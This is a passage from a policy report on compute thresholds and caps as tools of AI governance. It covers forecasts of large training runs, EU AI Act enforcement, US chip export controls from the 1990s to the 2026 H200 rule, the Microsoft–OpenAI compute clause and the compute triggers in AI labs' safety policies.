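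Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside the predicted interval. This provides only limited support, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar forecast, with about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and a plausible range of 10 to 80. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement should add little confidence.

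Later evidence suggests that the forecasts may be too high for the largest models. Epoch AI had identified 33 models by mid-2025, which was consistent with the forecast of 45 by the end of that year. But in July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26. If the largest run had kept growing four- or fivefold a year, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP by then.

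Companies may have stopped disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their largest runs. They have also changed how they use compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes developers putting a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training methods, and notes that evaluators did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If developers are using that much compute for experiments, the assumption that 40 percent of compute goes to training released models is probably too high, and a count of large models will increasingly understate the amount of AI research.

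Outsiders can't count the models above the threshold very precisely. Of the 33 models listed, eight have no numerical estimate. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2 in tests on models with known totals, and a dozen of the listed models have estimates no more than 2.2 times the threshold. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Even Claude Opus 4, one of the two models counted as above 10^26, has an estimated range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Regulators therefore depend on developers to report crossing a threshold, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether companies were stopping just short of one.

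### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the largest model trained so far. Kumar and Manning describe one version that would cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that model's compute. They estimate that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. By their median estimates, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

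A steady workload suits an agency with a fixed staff, and it fits the advice of Erben and colleagues to apply the EU's duties to the 10 to 20 most advanced models. With Grok 4 as the largest training run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's and half of California's.

But a relative threshold would move in jumps. Before February 2025, the largest released model on Epoch's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. The release of Grok-3 would have raised it ninefold. Developers also couldn't tell whether they were over the threshold without knowing their competitors' compute, which is often secret.

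Kumar and Manning say that whether a relative threshold makes sense depends on where the risk comes from. If society adapts to each generation of models, then only the newest ones need close attention. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer after another company trains a larger model. A relative threshold works better for allocating inspectors' time than for judging danger, and it would be useless as a cap, because the companies under it could raise it by training larger models.

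### Does compute predict risk?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a fixed threshold cannot capture the relationship between compute and risk, which is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models now regularly outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier, because data and training methods have improved. She recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

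Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, strengthened the objection. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on the smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models get part of their ability from compute used while answering, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between training compute and ability has weakened but still recommend a compute threshold.

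Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They would use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then base decisions about safeguards on evaluations of what those models can do. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, which gives the filter a practical advantage over capability tests. Belfield notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, by which time someone may have stolen it.

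Using a compute threshold only as a first filter is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since regulators can clear those on closer inspection, though this takes extra work. It works less well for models like o1-mini, because a regulator that relies on the filter never examines models below the threshold. The EU can fill part of this gap by designating smaller models as posing systemic risk, if someone notices them.

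Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Duties would start when a developer's annual spending on AI research, or on compute, passed a set amount, and would then cover everything the developer does, including how it protects its algorithms and its internal systems. OpenAI would have been covered whatever the size of o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a new model trained below the threshold should count as covered if it uses a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. That question becomes harder to avoid once AI systems do research, but regulators wouldn't need to answer it under a test based on the company.

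The case for regulating whole companies rather than individual training runs is stronger after AGI, when most of the important activity may happen inside a company without producing one large training run. Regulating companies also comes closer to a quota, because a regulator would need to know a company's total spending or compute. The regulator would still have to define what counts as AI research. Hooker's objection applies to using compute to measure one model's danger, but a limit on a company's total research compute doesn't depend on any single model being dangerous because it is large.

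### What regulators have enforced

None of these measures has limited how much compute anyone may use. Even SB 1047, the strictest of them, would have let a developer with an adequate safety plan train a model of any size. Several have also had little time to work. The executive order lasted less than 15 months, New York's law has not taken effect, and South Korea is not yet imposing fines.

The EU's record is the most informative so far. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the power to fine their providers followed in August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models,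 block market access*, 2026).

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act to send companies two sets of written questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first questions to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set, which reportedly went to some of the most advanced developers, asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. In Mondaq's account, neither set was about how much compute a model had used. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

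Such requests can lead to a formal evaluation, but the Commission has few people to carry one out. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 is right, there will be about two models per staff member, not counting modified versions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) records criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

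More staff would help with the AI Act's existing duties but wouldn't give the Commission the figures it would need for a quota. This is because providers notify the Commission about individual models and never have to report how they used the rest of their chips.

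## Processing-power limits in export control

Export control is the main area of law in which a government has denied people computing power. A US exporter needs a licence to send hardware above a set speed to certain countries, and the Commerce Department normally refuses licences for some buyers. Almost all of these limits apply to a single machine or chip, so a buyer can collect any number of slower ones. Two recent rules also limited the total quantity a country could buy. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 never took effect, and the H200 rule of January 2026 covers only China and Macau.

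### Supercomputers in the 1990s

After the Cold War, the Commerce Department measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It wanted to keep fast machines away from foreign weapons designers. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy essentially nothing. The hard cases were the 50 countries in tier 3, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace how the limit for these countries rose:

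| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

That is almost a thousandfold increase in ten years, or a doubling roughly every year. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which put the 28,000 limit into the regulations, cited continuing technological progress as the reason. Computers did keep getting faster, and by 2004 a new desktop performed between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the 1996 limit for military users.

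But computers of a given speed were still as useful to militaries as before. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, and they could still design a fighter on a machine of that speed after it became cheap. The government raised the limits because it could no longer control such machines, and it rarely asked what a foreign military would do with them. GAO, Congress's audit agency, repeatedly complained about this.

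The last increase also relied on a bad forecast. The White House told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would reach about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO checked with the ten manufacturers the White House had named and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Commerce had not studied the foreign market, and its officials explained that industry had already made its case informally. An industry coalition had asked for the increase. If a regulator has to keep raising a limit, the companies it restricts will supply much of the evidence for each increase, and they have an interest in a higher limit.

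Buyers could also get around the limit by linking computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had used uncontrolled parts to build clusters with speeds of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. The State Department thought clustering made the controls unworkable, but a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not match a single fast machine. Experts at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were easier to build than to run. This disagreement is settled for AI, because every frontier training run uses a cluster. A limit on the speed of each chip makes a cluster more expensive to build and operate, but does not limit its size.

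The separate limits for military and civilian users lasted only until 2000. They required the US government to know what a buyer would do with a computer, which it often didn't. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and a Chinese military research institute got a Sun Microsystems machine through a distributor in Hong Kong. China refused all inspections until 1998, and by 2002 the United States had a backlog of about 700 inspections. A quota that depends on how a company uses its chips would have the same problem, although domestic regulators would have the legal power to inspect.

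### The change of metric in 2006

Commerce abandoned MTOPS in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed in large quantities for multimedia. These operations had little scientific use, and counting them could overstate a computer's scientific capability by a factor of two. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only operations on 64-bit numbers:

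adjusted peak performance = peak 64-bit speed × weight

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which handle whole lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors, because vector machines came closer to their peak speed on real scientific problems. The limit became 0.75 "weighted teraflops". A computer without vector processors could therefore perform 2.5 trillion operations per second before exporting it required a licence, and a vector machine could perform 0.83 trillion.

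Commerce's choice was sensible for simulating nuclear explosions, but AI later made operations on short numbers matter most. Any unit of compute reflects the problems people were solving when they chose it. The new limit also became outdated quickly. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* records that governments raised it again in 2011, and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* records another increase in 2016. One H100 performs about 34 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or about 10 weighted teraflops even at the lower weight, which is more than 13 times the 2006 limit.

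Changing the unit also relaxed the rule. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. GAO's *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that under the new limit all but one of them could go to countries such as China without a licence or any conditions. The auditors also couldn't work out why 0.75 was chosen, because the government had not documented how it reached the decision. Regulators who changed the unit of a compute quota could also loosen it without appearing to.

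### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the United States began to control exports of AI chips and again counted low-precision operations when measuring a chip's performance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), companies needed a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China, which the Bureau would normally refuse. The rule covered a chip if its speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, the figure given in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

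Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600. Because the rule restricted only chips that met both, a designer could avoid it by lowering whichever measure was easier to give up. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but had a transfer rate of 400. It then modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, which scored 15,824, more than three times the limit, but was still legal because its transfer rate was below 600. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

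The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later. It dropped the transfer-rate condition and used two measures of the chip itself:

total processing performance (TPP) = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

At 16 bits, the H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing that by the chip's area, 814 square millimetres, gives a density of 19.4. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. The density test addressed a second workaround, which was to split a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each below 4,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 fell under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more.

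Milder controls applied to chips somewhat below these levels. According to Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, they covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, or a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a density of 2.9 and a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. Wiley also describes an exemption for chips that are not meant for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded that limit, so the company sold China a slower version with a TPP of about 4,700.

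The H20 was poorly suited to training but better at inference than its TPP suggested. Its TPP was 15 percent of an H100's, but it could read from memory about a fifth faster, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can generate text. Neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well, then agreed that summer to let sales resume. The 2023 rule greatly reduced the speed of the chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China, since the H800 had been almost seven times as fast as the H20. But because the rule set a precise limit, designers could also build chips to fit it.

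Some companies complained that the 2022 rule was too complicated and had taken effect too quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. Announcing a compute quota well in advance would create the same incentive to stockpile.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

President Biden's administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the framework would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured buyers. It divided countries into three groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists 18 allies that were exempt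 from the restrictions, including Japan, the United Kingdom and France. The framework would have barred sales of advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries, and capped sales to the remaining countries, of which there were about 120.

The Framework set the caps in TPP. Dividing them by 15,824 gives the number of H100s:

| Route for countries in the middle group | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
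|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Approved local company, by the end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| Approved company from the US or an ally | 7 percent of its AI compute in any one country | Depends on the company |

The country allocation of 49,900 H100s is half the size of the cluster in this report's first worked example. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days, so a country that bought its full allocation could train several models a year above the threshold in California's SB 53. The Framework limited how many chips a country could accumulate, but not what it trained with them.

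Setting the allocation in TPP instead of a number of chips was a good decision because a country could not have multiplied its computing power by waiting for a faster chip. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same allocation would have covered only about 21,900 of them. The allocation did not account for memory speed, however.

The allocation did not cap a country's total chip purchases. Small orders did not count towards it, so thirty universities or companies that each bought 1,700 H100s would together have more chips after one year than the allocation allowed over three. An approved local company could buy more than six times the national allocation on its own. A government could also double the allocation by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls.

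For companies from the United States and its allies, the limits were shares of their compute. An approved company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States itself. A company with a million H100-equivalents could put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, well above Malaysia's own allocation. No government has come closer to adopting a quota on shares of compute, although these limits restricted the location of the chips and not their use. They would have been much easier to check than the 15 percent limit on capabilities research in Larsen and Dean's proposal, because a data centre stays in one country while its chips can switch tasks within seconds.

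The two kinds of limit would also have changed differently over time. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it will reach about 135 million by the end of 2027. Over those two years, a country's full allocation would shrink from 0.25 percent of the stock to 0.04 percent, while a company's 7 percent limit would grow with its fleet. The Framework would thus have tightened steadily for countries that bought their own chips and hardly at all for those that hosted American cloud companies, which was probably part of its purpose.

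The Framework also restricted model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes it as a framework for both exports and security. The Framework required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to countries outside the allied group. Models with published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published one. The weights rule prevented companies from undermining the chip caps by training a model at home and then sending it abroad. Because the threshold depended partly on the best published model, each stronger one would have exempted some closed models.

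Exporters had 120 days to comply, and a year for some of the data-centre security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Trump administration withdrew the Framework in May 2025, two days before the first deadline. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that Commerce told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. No country used up its allocation and no company had to prove it met the 7 percent limit, so nobody knows whether the limits would have worked. The Framework showed that officials could write a detailed quota in units exporters could calculate, and that a new government could withdraw it by announcement.

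### The H200 rule

In January 2026 the United States began to consider allowing sales to China of chips far better than the H20. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit covers part of what TPP doesn't measure. The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so this time the regulator seems to have set the TPP limit just above an existing chip.

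The rule also limits quantity. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may be no more than half of the total TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States. Both totals run from the product's first American sale to the date of the licence application. Suppose Nvidia has sold a million H200s to American customers. It could then apply to sell 500,000 to China:

500,000 × 15,824 ≈ 7.9 billion TPP

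That is ten times what the Diffusion Framework would have allowed a friendly country such as India under ordinary licences. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, claims that the rule permits up to 900,000 chips, twice what China's own factories could make in 2026. Reaching 900,000 would require American sales of 1.8 million. Introl is a weak source for such a large number, and the rule itself contains no absolute figure.

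Tying the limit to American sales avoids the main weakness of the MTOPS limits, because regulators don't have to keep raising it as production grows. But the limit follows sales of one product. Once American customers switch from the H200 to newer chips, the Chinese allowance will stop growing, and China would need a new rule to get the next generation. Each eligible product also has its own allowance, so the total depends on how many such chips American companies sell. Because the ratio is based on chips sold rather than chips in use, it can't guarantee that the United States keeps a two-to-one lead in working hardware.

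Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that exports to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, and that President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of similar chips the day before the rule took effect. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States before they can go to China, which lets the government charge the duty.

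There is little sign that the 50 percent limit has held back any sales. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported in January that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was rejecting the H200. Sacks was a party to the dispute, but AI Central's report of a collapse in Nvidia's Chinese market share also suggests that China's wish to rely on its own chips limited shipments more than the American rule did. If Chinese buyers don't want enough H200s to reach the cap, these sales provide no evidence about how well it works.

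### Smuggling and rented chips

The limits apply only to exports the government knows about. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is nearly three times what the Diffusion Framework would have let a country in the middle group buy over three years on ordinary licences. The range is wide because the estimate has to rely on news reports, court cases and online advertisements, and skilled smugglers leave no such traces.

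Criminal cases give firmer but much smaller numbers. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* values the H100s and H200s in one federal smuggling investigation at $160 million, or about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Prosecutors made the case public on 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced he would allow H200 sales to China. Legal sales could make smuggling H200s less profitable, but smugglers would still have reason to carry newer chips that China can't legally buy.

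A Chinese developer can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in Malaysia or Thailand. Export rules cover shipments of chips, and renting involves none. Heffernan recounts accusations that Moonshot AI gained access this way. Such use is even harder to estimate than smuggling because there are no missing shipments to find. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 H100s. A foreign customer who rented that many for 75 days could finish a similar training run, and only the cloud company would have records of it. The world's large stock of rented chips therefore weakens any limit that applies only to chip sales.

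The H200 rule partly closes this gap, but only for the chips it covers. An exporter must give the government a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and obtain a description of how the data centre checks its customers. A cloud company must also promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to users who aren't on the licence. These conditions regulate remote use, which the 1990s rules never did. Once the chips are in China, though, American officials would have to rely largely on the buyer's account of who is using them.

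Members of Congress have proposed broader measures. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require licences for foreign access to controlled chips over the internet. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be able to verify their location. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, much as it has over arms sales. Only the Remote Access Security Act deals with rented compute, and it sets no limit on how much access is allowed. To enforce a quota on rented compute, Commerce would also need cloud companies to report how many chip-hours each foreign customer used, and a way to identify customers that were really the same company.

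## Compute limits in contracts and company policies

For several years, a contract with OpenAI limited how large an AI model Microsoft could train. This limit, which had a commercial purpose, is one of very few known compute caps on a major AI developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind once included compute thresholds in their safety policies, but reaching a threshold only required the company to run tests.

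### Microsoft's original limit

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Bloomberg (2025) that under the deal Microsoft would build the chips and data centres, OpenAI would build AGI, and Microsoft would get a licence to the resulting models. The contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the ban was to last until 2030.

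Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train. Suleyman told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale, but they described the cap in their own words rather than quoting him. When he discussed the ban on AGI work with Bloomberg a month later, he didn't mention a compute limit.

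Goldman and Kahn give no number, and their explanation of the unit is confusing because they define it as operations per second, then call it a rough measure of the total computing power used in training. A cap on operations per second would limit the size of Microsoft's cluster, but Microsoft could still train a larger model by running the cluster for longer. A cap on total operations would count that extra time. A cap on the total seems more likely, since the article describes a limit on how large a model could be.

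It is hard to tell how much the cap held Microsoft back. The company built small models, including the Phi family, but The Decoder attributes this to cost, after OpenAI failed to deliver a cheaper model called Arrakis. Microsoft could also sell OpenAI's best models, which gave it less reason to spend billions on a competitor. By June 2026, about seven months after the ban ended, Suleyman claimed in Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* that Microsoft was "neck and neck" with the best models of a few months earlier. If he was right, the cap may have done little damage, or Microsoft may have been rich enough to catch up quickly.

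### Deciding when AGI has arrived

Under the 2019 contract, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder, the clause was meant to keep such a powerful technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy.

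The 36-page contract became public only as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every term in that definition is open to dispute. For example, the parties could disagree about how autonomous a system must be to qualify as "highly autonomous", or about who should measure the work.

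In 2023 the companies added a financial test called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits due to investors. Microsoft's share of those profits was $92 billion at the time, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that put the total at about $100 billion. The AI only had to be capable of earning the money, and Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether it was. The test was a bad measure of what an AI system can do, because a very capable system might earn little in a competitive market and a mediocre product with a huge number of users might pass.

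By 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was publicly suggesting that AGI was within sight, while Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella dismissed such claims as hype and proposed a much harder test, global economic growth of 10 percent a year. Each position suited the executive's company, because a declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. A quota that starts or ends when AI systems automate AI research would invite the same argument.

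### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft on 28 October 2025 that allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, the models would be "subject to compute thresholds". An independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI.

The limit applied only to models that Microsoft built using OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft could still train models of any size from scratch, but that distinction would have been difficult to police. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods as well as its models, and engineers can't easily forget methods they have read about. Deciding whether a later model "used" those methods could require a court to examine years of Microsoft's research.

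The announcement also leaves out what would happen when a model crossed a threshold. Microsoft might have had to stop, pay more or ask for permission. If it had to stop, the thresholds were caps as this report uses the term. Otherwise, they were closer to the triggers in AI law. The unit is also unclear, because OpenAI described the thresholds as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today", which could refer to the hardware or to the total compute of a training run.

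Whatever the unit, the thresholds probably didn't restrict Microsoft at first. Suppose they were set at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time. If the largest runs grew four- or fivefold a year, they would take about a year and a half to reach that amount, and Microsoft was starting from behind. The thresholds would have mattered most if Microsoft had tried to overtake OpenAI using OpenAI's own methods.

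The limit would end when OpenAI declared AGI, or perhaps only once the panel agreed. The announcement ties the end of revenue sharing to the panel's verification, but the compute thresholds only to AGI "being declared". If that wording matches the contract, OpenAI alone could have lifted the limit. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, which would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and, after verification, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but it also had a reason to wait, because Microsoft could then have trained models of any size with OpenAI's methods.

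The panel was to verify AGI, but the announcement names nobody to check Microsoft's compute. Microsoft runs its own data centres, so OpenAI couldn't have measured that compute from outside and would have had to rely on Microsoft's reports, on audit rights that the companies didn't make public, or on a lawsuit.

Neither company explained why it kept the number secret. Companies usually keep such contract terms confidential, and competitors could have learned from this number how large a model Microsoft could build and perhaps how much compute OpenAI expected AGI to need. The secrecy caused the two companies few problems, since both knew the figure, but nobody else could tell whether Microsoft was complying or whether the limit was low enough to matter.

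The clause mainly served OpenAI, which could license its methods to Microsoft without letting Microsoft use them to build much larger systems. Microsoft accepted it as part of a favorable deal that gave it a stake of roughly 27 percent in the restructured OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and a promise from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to Suleyman, OpenAI wanted to buy more compute from other providers, and in return Microsoft got the right to develop its own AI.

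This also explains why the limit applied before AGI and lapsed afterwards. OpenAI was protecting a commercial lead on the way to AGI, whereas safety proposals such as the AI Futures Project's August plan start their limits once AI systems can automate the work. A regulator could copy the form of the clause, a compute limit tied to a capability that experts verify, but would have to make the limit start at that point instead of ending.

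### What happened to the limit in 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure investors and customers. It said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. It also said that the day's news did not change any of the terms published in October, which would include the compute thresholds.

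Two months later the companies amended the agreement. The announcements by OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) use the same terms and never mention AGI, the expert panel or compute thresholds.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Through any cloud provider |
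| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds on models built with OpenAI's property | Until AGI is declared | Not mentioned |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect, and he notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are very probably right about the payments and the exclusive rights, because a declaration of AGI would no longer change either.

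The public texts do not establish whether the compute thresholds still bind Microsoft or ended after only six months. An amendment normally leaves the terms it doesn't touch in force, and OpenAI still has the same reason to limit what Microsoft builds with its methods. But if the companies deleted the whole process for declaring AGI, they also deleted the event that would have ended the thresholds. They would then have had to drop the thresholds or give them a new end date, and neither company has announced either change.

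Outsiders learned more about the money than about the compute limit. Within weeks, The Information reported that the cap on revenue sharing was $38 billion. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* repeats the figure, which Reuters could not immediately verify. Investors considering OpenAI's planned share sale needed to know how much it owed Microsoft, but had much less reason to ask how large a model Microsoft was allowed to train.

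### Compute triggers in safety policies

Starting in 2023, the leading developers promised to test their models for dangerous abilities at set intervals during development. They measured the intervals in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company uses twice as much compute and its methods become twice as efficient, its effective compute rises fourfold.

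| Company | Original trigger for new tests | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A 4-fold increase, and every three months | Since February 2026, periodic Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | An increase of more than 2-fold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Since April 2025, tests of every frontier model it plans to release and of internal agents that are substantially more capable |
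| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A 6-fold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (both stated as aims) | Since February 2025, regular tests with no stated multiple |

Anthropic's original policy shows how such a trigger can work. The company wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still a 6-fold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. It planned to test after every 4-fold increase, so it expected to see the warning before the model gained that ability. The plan depended on the tests being sensitive enough and on abilities growing fairly smoothly with effective compute.

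A trigger based on effective compute also requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. At that rate, OpenAI would have had to test about every three months, Anthropic every seven and Google DeepMind every nine (ignoring their other triggers). If AI systems took over the research and effective compute grew 100-fold a year, the intervals would shrink to about two, four and five months. A rule that requires a report every few months doesn't adjust to the pace of progress, so the companies gave up a feature that would have been most useful after AGI.

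They had a good reason to be dissatisfied with it, though, because effective compute can't be measured directly. Anthropic proposed to infer it from a model's performance, such as how well the model predicted text, by estimating how much compute older methods would have needed to get the same result. That works tolerably while developers improve models mainly by training them on more text. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at coding or mathematics without a matching improvement in predicting text, so the estimate depends heavily on which test the company uses. A regulator checking the estimate would need access to the models as well as the chips.

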